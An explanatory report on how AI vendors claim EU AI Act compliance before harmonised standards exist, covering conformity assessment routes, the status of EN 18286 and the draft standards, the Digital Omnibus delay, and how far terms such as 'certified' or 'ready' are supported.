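# AI vendors' claims of regulatory compliance before the standards exist

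## What makes an AI product compliant with the EU AI Act, and who decides?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems in the EU. It is essentially a product-safety law. As with lifts, toys or medical devices, a company must show that its product meets certain legal requirements before selling it. Companies already advertise AI products as "AI Act compliant", "AI Act ready" or "certified". These are compliance claims, public statements by a vendor that its product or organisation meets a law. How much such a claim means depends on what the law requires of the product and who has checked it. Most of the technical standards for checking these claims were still unfinished in December 2026.

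For most products, the company selling the system assesses it, signs a declaration about it and puts it on the market. Public authorities get involved only afterwards, if at all. An independent body must examine the system beforehand only in a minority of cases, and in some of those this requirement depends on whether the standards exist.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer. In the European Commission's example, a firm that develops a tool for screening CVs is the provider and a bank that uses it is the deployer.

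In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also changed some of the rules on who assesses what, so older descriptions of the procedure can be out of date. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the additions and deletions.

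### The risk classes

A system's risk class depends on its use, not its technology. Article 5 bans a few practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet and, since 2 December 2026, systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Nearly all of the detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems. Article 50 adds transparency duties for certain systems. People must be able to know that they are dealing with a chatbot, and providers of systems that generate images, audio or text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Everything else counts as minimal risk. Separate duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task.

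An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex I lists existing EU product safety laws. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside assessment. AI-based medical software is a typical case. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and insurance, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

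The provider has a large say in how its system is classified. Classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", which Article 3 ties to the provider's description in the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales material. If a company's manual describes a text-analysis tool as general office software but its brochure describes it as a way to rank job applicants, the brochure also helps determine the tool's legal class.

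The provider also makes the first judgement on whether an exception applies. Under Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and only performs a narrow procedural task, improves completed human work, spots patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment. Software that only converts CVs into a common format could plausibly qualify, but software that profiles candidates cannot, because profiling people always makes an Annex III system high-risk. A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database, but national authorities see the reasoning only if they ask for it.

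### What the law requires of a high-risk system

Articles 9 to 15 hold the requirements for the system, and Article 17 adds one for the provider's organisation. In one line each, the provider must:

- Article 9: identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, until the remaining risk is acceptable.
- Article 10: use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and examine them for bias.
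- Article 11: write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, before sale, and keep it current.
- Article 12: build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- Article 13: give deployers instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy and limits.
- Article 14: design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it.
- Article 15: reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and hold it over time.
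- Article 17: run a documented quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, monitoring and correction.

Whether a product complies depends largely on how one reads the words "acceptable", "appropriate" and "sufficiently". Article 8 adds that compliance must take account of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, which offers little guidance in a field with little settled practice. In *Standard Setting*, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) ask of Article 9, as an example, to whom the remaining risk should be acceptable. They contrast AI with food safety, where specialists can set a limit for lead in parts per million and a laboratory can test a sample against it. They think experts are unlikely to set such numerical limits for AI, because its uses are too diverse and there are no decades of experience with the products. Two competent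 and honest providers could therefore read Article 9 and disagree about whether the same hiring tool complies.

### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

The EU left these gaps on purpose. The European Ombudsman explains that EU product legislation has followed a "New Approach" since 1985, in which the law states essential requirements and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

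For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two standards organisations independent of the EU institutions. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards with technical experts from the national standards bodies. The national bodies comment on a complete draft, a stage called enquiry, and later vote on the revised version. If the vote succeeds, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for a fee. The standard has no special legal effect until the Commission has checked that it matches the Act and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

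Once a standard is cited, Article 40 requires authorities to presume that a system which follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission says this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a product has to disprove its conformity. The provider is not immune, since the authority may still succeed.

The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Pouget and colleagues point out that drafters sometimes drop material that is too controversial at the enquiry stage, so the finished standard may cover less than the Commission asked for. A provider that follows a cited standard on risk management gets no presumption that it meets the Act's requirements on data quality. An annex to each cited standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act, so a buyer who hears that a product "follows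 the harmonised standard" can look up which requirements that standard covers.

If the standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, with the same legal effect. A provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Article 42 grants some narrower presumptions of compliance. For example, a system trained and tested on data from the kind of setting in which it will operate is presumed to meet the data-quality requirement on that point, even without a standard.

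### Who carries out the assessment

The provider of a high-risk system must put it through conformity assessment before sale, even if no standard exists. This procedure shows whether the system meets the legal requirements, and Article 43 specifies who carries it out.

For points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover every listed area except biometrics, the provider assesses conformity by internal control, with no outside party involved. Annex VI, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces, sets out the procedure. The provider verifies its quality management system against Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements for the system, and verifies that the design, the development process and the plans for monitoring after sale agree with that documentation. The rule contains no condition about standards, so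 the provider of a CV-screening tool uses internal control whether it follows a cited standard, ignores one, or has none to follow.

Different rules apply to the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation of people, and emotion recognition. A provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. A provider must use a notified body if it has applied no harmonised standard or only part of one, or if neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body need assess only the restricted part. The market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules for products on sale, replaces the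 notified body when the system is to be used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions.

Without standards, therefore, the provider of a system that reads emotions from faces cannot use self-assessment, while the provider of one that filters job applicants still can. The legal text does not extend the biometric rule to all high-risk systems. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 43* makes the same distinction between point 1 and points 2 to 8. The 2026 amendment did not change this distinction. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it replaced only the third paragraph of Article 43, on products.

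That third paragraph covers products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. Their manufacturers follow the procedure in their own sector's law, which then also covers the AI requirements and the provider's quality management system. Some sector laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. The amended paragraph allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the AI requirements. Until those exist, manufacturers cannot use this option for products containing high-risk AI. A system that falls under both annexes follows the sector's procedure.

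The Digital Omnibus also made the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, responsible for certain assessments before sale. These cover only systems that the office supervises, mainly those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and only where Article 43 already requires an outside assessment. Notified bodies carry out the assessments on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays them directly.

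Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III areas, which currently use internal control. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to take over.

### Declaration, marking and the word "certified"

After the assessment, the provider draws up and signs an EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the system and states that it meets the requirements. By drawing up the declaration, the provider takes legal responsibility for that statement. The provider must keep the declaration available to authorities for ten years. It also affixes the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the system digitally. Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in the EU database.

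The Act defines the CE marking as the provider's own indication that a system conforms, though buyers may take it for official approval. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the letters "CE". Article 48 requires the number to appear also in any promotional material that mentions that the system fulfils the requirements for CE marking. So if a vendor that follows these rules advertises a high-risk system's CE marking without a number, the vendor assessed the system itself.

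A provider must repeat the assessment if it makes a substantial modification, meaning a change that it did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count. A notified body's certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years before reassessment.

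Advertising often blurs who is responsible for a statement of conformity. A self-declaration is a statement the vendor issues on its own responsibility. The EU declaration of conformity is a self-declaration, even where a notified body has examined the system first. In certification, an independent body issues the statement, against stated criteria. Under the procedures of Article 43, notified bodies issue these certificates. A company whose hiring tool goes through internal control therefore has no AI Act certificate, and the law does not require one. Accreditation is official confirmation that a certification body is competent to certify. Because it applies to certifiers and not to products, the phrase "accredited AI system" has no clear meaning in this scheme.

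A vendor's certificate may be genuine but cover something other than what the AI Act requires. One such certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes. According to the European Commission, the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new European standard.

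### Complying without a standard, or with nothing to comply with

Harmonised standards are voluntary. Pouget and colleagues note that a provider may choose not to follow them and instead work from its own reading of the Act, with the help of guides, books or legal opinions. A company can therefore meet the requirements before any standard exists, and its claim of compliance is not false merely because it predates the standards.

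But the provider must then show compliance without the help of the presumption. Article 17 requires it to document how it ensures compliance wherever it has not fully applied the standards or they do not cover a requirement. Article 16 requires it to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. For a hiring tool, the provider needs a file, completed before the first sale, that states what error rate it accepted, for which groups of applicants, and why its tests were good enough to measure that rate. A vendor without such a file has little basis for claiming compliance, whether or not the standards are finished. An authority may read the file and disagree, and if the dispute continues, a court decides.

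Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

Most AI products are not high-risk, and the European Commission states that the majority of AI systems carry no additional legal obligations under the Act. A spam filter or a program that forecasts warehouse stock would normally have no obligations under Articles 9 to 15 and need neither an assessment nor a declaration. Article 4 requires the company to take some measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but sets no requirements for the product itself. Data protection and other laws still apply. A vendor that calls its spam filter "AI Act compliant" is probably telling the truth, but its competitors could make the same claim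 without changing their products.

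## Which standards for the AI Act exist in December 2026, and what do they cover?

Providers can follow only one harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. It covers a provider's quality management system, the written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI. The standards for the AI system itself, on matters such as risk, data and cybersecurity, were all still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that day.

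### How the standards fell behind

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the final text of the Act appeared, so the drafters began work while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the law. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas that the request covers: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

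On 30 September 2025, the technical boards that direct the work of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). Two weeks later, the boards allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft without a formal vote if the national bodies approve it at the enquiry stage. They also asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

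Skipping the vote saves months, but according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the drafters then put off dealing with the enquiry comments until the next version of the standard. The first edition could therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. The Commission still has to check it before citing it, which gives some protection. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and say that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders.

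Outsiders can't easily judge how well the drafting is going, because the drafts are confidential while the experts work on them. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026).

### The first harmonised standard

EN 18286:2026 went to enquiry as a draft dated October 2025. The catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal-approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so the first standard apparently didn't use the shortcut that would have let it skip that vote. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the standard as adopted on 12 July and legally effective from 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

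The citation creates only a narrow presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard especially to Article 17, on quality management. The standard gives no presumption that a provider's product is accurate or free of unlawful bias. Its Annex ZA sets out exactly what it covers.

Even BSI, the British national standards body, got this wrong when it announced its edition of the standard on 23 July 2026. Its *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) said that the standard provided "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The Commission had not yet cited the standard, so it provided no presumption at that point. Since October the phrase has still been too broad, because the presumption does not cover the whole Act.

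The October 2025 draft gives a good idea of what the standard requires. Under the draft, the provider must identify the rules that apply to it, write a strategy for complying with them and assign responsibilities. It also needs procedures for design, testing, data management, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights the system may affect.

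### The standards still in draft

*AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official portal on quality and standards, lists the main projects as they stood in July. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The table pairs each project with the article of the Act closest to its subject. The planned date is the common target CEN and CENELEC set in October 2025.

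| Standard | Subject | Related article | Stage and planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | 17 | Adopted July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development, Q4 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development, Q4 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | In development, Q4 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness: logging | 12 | In development, Q4 2026 |
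| prEN 18229-2 | Trustworthiness: transparency | 13 | In development, Q4 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Trustworthiness: human oversight | 14 | In development, Q4 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | 15 | In development, Q4 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development, Q4 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development, Q4 2026 |

The division of the work has changed. In November 2025, Portail Qualité listed a part of the trustworthiness standard that covered accuracy and robustness. The July 2026 sheet has no project with "robustness" in its title, although the Commission asked for a robustness standard. The sheet lists only some of the 35 projects, so the work may well continue under another number.

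According to the same sheet, the joint committee, JTC 21, has already published 18 documents. Hardly any of them help a provider show that it complies. Several are technical reports, including one on data governance, and one is a standard for the competence of professional AI ethicists. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that it follows a published European AI standard and still have no presumption of conformity.

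By October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose AI models. It instead refers their providers to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

### Why one standard proves little about a product

The requirements for a high-risk system depend on one another. For example, the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants has to decide, as part of risk management, which errors would do serious harm. That decision determines how accurate the tool needs to be. The accuracy figure is meaningful only if the test data resemble the real applicants, and the recruiter responsible for overriding bad rankings needs to know where the tool tends to fail. If the provider misjudges which errors are harmful, it can carry out all the later steps carefully and still sell a harmful product.

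EN 18286 organises this work but leaves most of the technical content to other standards. It calls for a procedure for managing data, while prEN 18284 covers how to judge whether the data are good enough and prEN 18283 covers how to measure bias. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex on how it fits with the other harmonised standards. For the scope of fundamental rights, the draft refers to an annex of prEN 18228, the risk management standard, which was only a working draft at the time.

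The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has no normative references, which are other documents that a user must apply in order to conform. Under that draft, a provider could conform without following any technical standard. Its staff could faithfully follow a complete set of procedures while its hiring tool still rejected older applicants too often because the company had set a lax threshold. An auditor who checked only whether the company followed its procedures could miss the problem.

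JTC 21 is preparing a guide to how the standards relate to one another. According to the abstract in CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the guide will be purely informative and will not give a presumption of conformity.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 differs

Before EN 18286 existed, companies often used ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, to show that they took AI seriously. Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can adopt it. The organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers, sets objectives, assesses risks against its own criteria and selects controls to address them. It must also consider how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. An outside body can audit the management system and issue a certificate. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, sets requirements for these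 bodies.

EN 18286 resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in some ways, and its draft includes a table of correspondences between the two. A company that already has a system for one will have done part of the work for the other. But ISO/IEC 42001 largely holds a company to the policy it has chosen, whereas the draft of EN 18286 describes quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. A company might decide under ISO/IEC 42001 that a certain error rate is acceptable to its business, and the Act could still forbid it. ISO/IEC 42001 also gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

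Neither standard sets a pass mark for a product, and both allow a company to limit the management system to part of its organisation. A firm could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers its cloud division but not the division that builds its hiring tool.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Under the original Act, duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III would have begun on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus postponed the first date by sixteen months and the second by twelve. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties had been due to start.

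| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; rules on notified bodies, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency about chatbots; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | The added bans; marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
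| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing a good part of the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). A vendor that says its chatbot tells users they are talking to a machine is claiming to meet a duty that already applies, and an authority can check that claim now.

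If a vendor says in December 2026 that its CV-screening tool meets the high-risk requirements in Articles 9 to 15, no authority can yet penalise the vendor for failing to meet them, and the vendor has not had to carry out a conformity assessment. The claim may still be true, but it is partly a prediction that the vendor's reading of words like "appropriate" will be consistent with standards that nobody has published, for a product that will probably have changed several times by December 2027.

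### The case for and against the delay

The EU legislators gave the missing standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament also mentions that member states had not yet set up the national authorities that govern the Act. Without the delay, a small company would have had to interpret the law itself, base its documentation on that interpretation, and perhaps redo much of it when the standards arrived. Providers of emotion-recognition software would generally have needed a notified body because the standards were missing. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks, which use AI in credit decisions, were pleased to have more time.

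However, most Annex III providers can comply without standards, and the Commission could have issued common specifications instead. The delay also affects people who had no part in it. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects someone in 2027, that person can still turn to data protection or discrimination law, but the AI Act will not have required the vendor to test the tool for bias. Some of these tools may never have to meet that requirement, because a later start date lets more products qualify for the exemption for systems already on the market.

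The argument for delay seems fairly strong for biometric systems and regulated products, because without standards their providers cannot use a compliance route that the law would otherwise allow. It is weaker for hiring or credit tools, where a standard would only make compliance cheaper and more predictable.

Under the final law, the duties start on fixed dates in 2027 and 2028, even if the standards are late again. The Commission had originally proposed to tie their start to the availability of standards, with those dates as the latest possible start. EN 18286 took about nine months from enquiry to adoption and another three until the Commission cited it. A draft that entered enquiry in December 2026 and moved at the same speed would gain legal effect in December 2027, the month the Annex III duties start. Skipping the formal vote might shorten that somewhat, but providers would still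 have very little time to apply the standard before they had to comply.

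## What do vendors claim, and what would support each claim?

Vendors began advertising compliance well before the first harmonised standard existed. In October 2025 the hiring platform Sapia.ai announced that the certification body Sensiba had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001. The press release, *Sapia.ai Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification for Responsible AI Management*, presents the certificate as a reason to be confident that Sapia.ai's systems already meet the AI Act's governance obligations and are "compliant by design".

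A buyer can test a compliance claim by asking which product it covers, which legal duty it concerns, when it was true, what evidence supports it and who checked that evidence. Sapia.ai names its evidence and its checker, Sensiba. But Sensiba checked how the company manages AI, while the claim is about the company's AI systems.

To see what better support would look like, suppose a company sells a tool for ranking CVs, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and calls the tool "AI Act compliant" on its website.

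The real claims below illustrate how vendors word things, but they can't show how common each wording is. The nearest thing to a systematic count is Sprinkling Act's *EU AI Act Readiness* (2026), which screened the public material of 50 European AI companies in April 2026. It classed 74% of them as having high-risk systems and found that 96% had no public position on the AI Act. Sprinkling Act sells advice on preparing for conformity assessment, so it has an interest in finding companies unprepared. But if its figure is roughly right, far more companies say nothing about their compliance than exaggerate it.

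### "Compliant" and "ready"

An unqualified claim that a product is "compliant" means that it meets every duty the law places on it. To support that claim for a hiring tool, the vendor would need a complete file on Articles 9 to 15 and Article 17. TestGorilla, which sells tests for job applicants, makes a narrower claim in *What the EU AI Act means for how you hire*, published before August 2026. It writes that it is "not claiming full compliance yet". Its management system is running, but the company is still finishing its legal documents, its materials for deployers and a formal audit process for AI features.

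Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, wrote in 2026 that it was already operating to "an EU AI Act-ready standard". No standard of that name exists. Workday does offer evidence. It screens its AI systems against the high-risk uses in Annex III, has improved its logging and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An outside party has verified that its management system is aligned with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST. This evidence covers the company's general programme. Workday doesn't identify a particular product as ready or list the duties it still has to meet. A dated list of those duties for one product would be good support for the word "ready".

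Compliance-software companies sell tools meant to get other companies ready for regulation. Klarvo advertises a "one-click export" of evidence for employers that use AI in hiring. Its software also pre-fills a fundamental rights impact assessment, which Klarvo calls mandatory for high-risk employment AI. But Article 27 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires this assessment only from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use certain credit and insurance systems. Many private employers could therefore produce an assessment that Article 27 doesn't require of them. *Why "Presumption of Conformity" Under the EU AI Act Changes the Compliance Game*, from Klarvo's competitor ISMS.online, promotes software that maps a company's records to clauses of the Act, but also warns that no product, certificate or toolkit gives complete legal protection.

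### "Aligned" and "certified"

"Aligned with" usually means that a vendor sees a resemblance between two documents. Eightfold, another hiring-software company, writes that ISO/IEC 42001 "aligns closely" with the Act's governance requirements and that its own certificate shows its internal systems "match the rigor of the law". Kovrr, a compliance-software company, reports in its guide *The EU AI Act's Missing Standards* (2026) that the committee drafting the European standards considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 but rejected it as a poor match for the Act.

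Eightfold also makes a much better claim on the same page. It has written the instructions for use that Article 13 requires for deployers, and an external auditor has confirmed that they contain all the required elements. Eightfold publishes both the instructions and the auditor's letter, so a buyer can see what the auditor looked at and for which duty. The auditor did not confirm that the accuracy figures in the instructions are right.

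A certificate's scope also matters. According to HRTech Cube's *Eightfold AI Achieves All Three Levels of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, Eightfold's certificate covers the framework that governs the design, development and operation of the AI behind its Talent Intelligence Platform. A buyer of that platform therefore knows that an auditor certified the framework and that the framework applies to the platform.

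"Certified" implies that an outside body issued a certificate. Parloa's *Enterprise Security & Governance*, an undated page from a company that sells AI agents for customer service, lists the EU AI Act among the company's certifications. It does not name the issuer of an AI Act certificate or the product covered. A customer-service AI agent would not normally need one, and it is hard to see which body could have issued it under the Act. In March 2026 DEKRA (2026), a testing company, announced what it called the first accreditation under the Act, which covers remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, but not chatbots or CV screening. Parloa offers full documentation on request, and a buyer should ask for the certificate.

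Health companies can make more precise claims because medical-device law already has a working system of outside assessment. Tandem Health's *Tandem's AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR Class IIa* names the product, the law, the device class and the review by a notified body. The product writes notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Its claim about the Medical Device Regulation is well supported, but it doesn't establish that the scribe meets the AI Act. In the Sprinkling Act screening, none of the 14 companies with sector certificates or licences had publicly worked out what the AI Act adds.

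TORTUS's *first AVT certified UKCA Class IIa* describes a similar British certification, dated 24 June 2026, and argues that "self-declaration is not validation". That warning is fair for the lowest class of medical device, whose compliance vendors can declare themselves, but the AI Act prescribes self-declaration for CV screening. The invented vendor is at fault only for implying that its ISO certificate can substitute for an AI Act certificate, not for lacking one.

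### Badges and private marks

Some badges reflect the vendor's own assessment of itself. IIO's *Trust Center* displays "ISO 42001 — 82% PASS" above a note that the company has mapped 58 controls and implemented 25 of them, which is 43%. IIO may be weighting some controls more heavily, but an ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't produce a percentage score. IIO also cites Articles 13, 14 and 72 of the AI Act beside its "Limited Risk" badge. Those articles apply to high-risk systems, though IIO may well follow them voluntarily. aiagens' *Trust Center* lists the AI Act as "Active" under "Compliance & Certifications", but the description reads only "designed for compliance".

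An outside company awards a private mark after checking the vendor against criteria that the company chose or wrote itself. Nemko, a Norwegian testing and certification company, sells an AI Trust Mark that combines requirements from the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. According to *An introduction to the AI Trust Mark* (Fernández, 2025), Nemko first puts the system in one of three risk classes, then reviews the vendor's processes and documentation. An independent reviewer validates the result, and follow-up checks take place after one and two years.

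The first mark went to a Samsung service that diagnoses problems in household appliances. In its announcement, *The first certification of AI granted* (2026), Nemko wrote that the mark "is promoted as" a seal confirming compliance with relevant regulations. It added that Samsung's service met international standards in performance and governance.

The review excludes direct testing, according to Fernández, and Nemko's webinar slides list bias, performance and explainability tests among the initial exclusions. Unless Nemko has since added such tests, its reviewers had to rely on Samsung's own results for performance. Fernández also notes that a vendor subject to a specific AI regulation needs further verification by an accredited body. So a buyer can take the mark as evidence that someone outside the company has read its procedures for that product. This is more specific to the product than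 an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it falls well short of showing legal conformity.

A buyer would also want to know what kind of support Nemko gave Samsung. Nemko Digital writes that it supported Samsung "throughout the full AI Trust Mark certification journey" and also issued the evaluation that set the risk class. Its partner, the Korean Standards Association, conducted interviews on site. Certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001 work under stricter rules. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board, NABCB, bars them from giving a client company-specific advice, recommending solutions for its AI systems or doing its internal audits. Nemko's support may have been purely administrative.

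Other marks check different things:

- TÜV AUSTRIA's *Trusted AI* certifies a particular application as robust, safe and suitable for defined uses. It accepts only supervised learning models, which learn from examples with known answers.
- TÜV SÜD offers a test mark for AI outside the Act's strict requirements, such as software that controls automatic sliding doors.
- Warden AI audits hiring tools for bias. Whippy (2026), whose AI recruiter passed, describes it as "certified for unbiased hiring".

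For the CV-ranking tool, Warden AI's kind of audit would be the most useful, since it tests what the software does to applicants. PageUp, another customer, says Warden AI compares outcomes across demographic groups and checks whether the software treats individuals equally. PageUp then claims that the monitoring ensures continued compliance with laws including the EU AI Act. A bias audit helps with data quality and accuracy, but that claim goes too far, because a tool could pass the audit and still keep no usable logs.

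### "Not high-risk"

For many products, the easiest claim to support is that the product isn't high-risk. Singla's *EU AI Act Compliance Checklist for Customer-Support Chatbots* puts most support chatbots in the limited-risk class, where the main duty is to disclose that the customer is talking to a machine. DigitalGenius' *The EU AI Act and your customer conversations* tells retailers that they don't need to redesign their product or file paperwork with a regulator. Both companies sell customer-service AI, but they are probably right, because ordinary customer support doesn't appear in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. If a bank extended its chatbot to judge whether customers qualify for a loan, the chatbot would become high-risk.

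Two AI scribes might look the same to a doctor and still belong to different legal classes. GLACIS's *Ambient AI scribes* (2026) advises that tools which only transcribe and summarise medical conversations are generally not high-risk, but can become so if they qualify as medical devices. Tandem's scribe is a Class IIa medical device. A vendor that claims "not high-risk" should be able to produce a short written classification of its product's intended purpose, and its sales material must not contradict that classification.

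The CV-ranking vendor is very unlikely to be able to support this claim. Ranking applicants is a listed use, and a tool that scores people from their personal data is almost certainly profiling them. Profiling rules out the exception in Article 6(3).

### Why vendors don't wait

Vendors have reasons to make compliance claims now. Sharma, the founder of Move78 International, writes in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* that many vendors may get their first serious question about the AI Act from a customer. Sharma points out that postponing the law doesn't postpone a contract renewal or a customer's risk review. Outside assurance can also save buyers a lot of work. In *Fair, transparent and audited*, inploi quotes a customer who called the company's Warden AI audit a shortcut through "six months of risk assessment".

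Early preparation is also useful. *Why Waiting for AI Standards Could Cost You* (Fernández Peñalver, 2025) recalls the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, a law on wireless products. Many companies put off their work until the harmonised standards appeared, then found that implementing them took much longer than expected, and conformity assessments became a bottleneck. Fernández Peñalver works for Nemko, which sells its mark as an interim measure until the AI standards arrive, but companies can follow the advice to document early without buying the mark. And since harmonised standards are voluntary, a vendor that has done the work should be free to say so before they exist.

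These are good reasons to prepare and to answer customers' questions, but weaker reasons to answer with just "compliant". Vendors face commercial pressure to use that word because a buyer comparing ten questionnaires may prefer the vendor that ticked "yes" to the one that attached three pages of qualifications.

### What the CV-screening vendor could put on file

The invented vendor's certificate is a reasonable start. An outside auditor has confirmed that the company has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own work. But Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* that ISO/IEC 42001 does not remove the duties the Act attaches to the product. The auditor hasn't established how often the tool rejects good applicants, or whether recruiters notice when it does.

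The missing evidence belongs in the quality management system, where Article 17 requires the provider to document what it relies on in place of harmonised standards. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the solutions the provider adopted. Kovrr recommends doing this one requirement at a time. For each, the vendor names a standard, an internal control or a documented method, and explains why it is good enough. Kovrr sells software for this purpose, but the advice is sound. A competent reviewer can open a log and see whether it explains an applicant's score, but can't check whether "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" satisfies Article 12 on logging.

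Bias is one of the harder requirements, because experts still disagree about how to measure it. Forster and colleagues propose two tests for job-matching systems that the vendor could adapt. In the first, the vendor counts how often each skill is assigned to men and to women in historical data. In their imagined example, 87% of the assignments of "cleaning" go to female-coded profiles and 91% of those of "electrical engineering" go to male-coded ones. Such a gap shows the vendor which skills to check, but it doesn't prove that the software is unfair, since it may reflect who has done these jobs.

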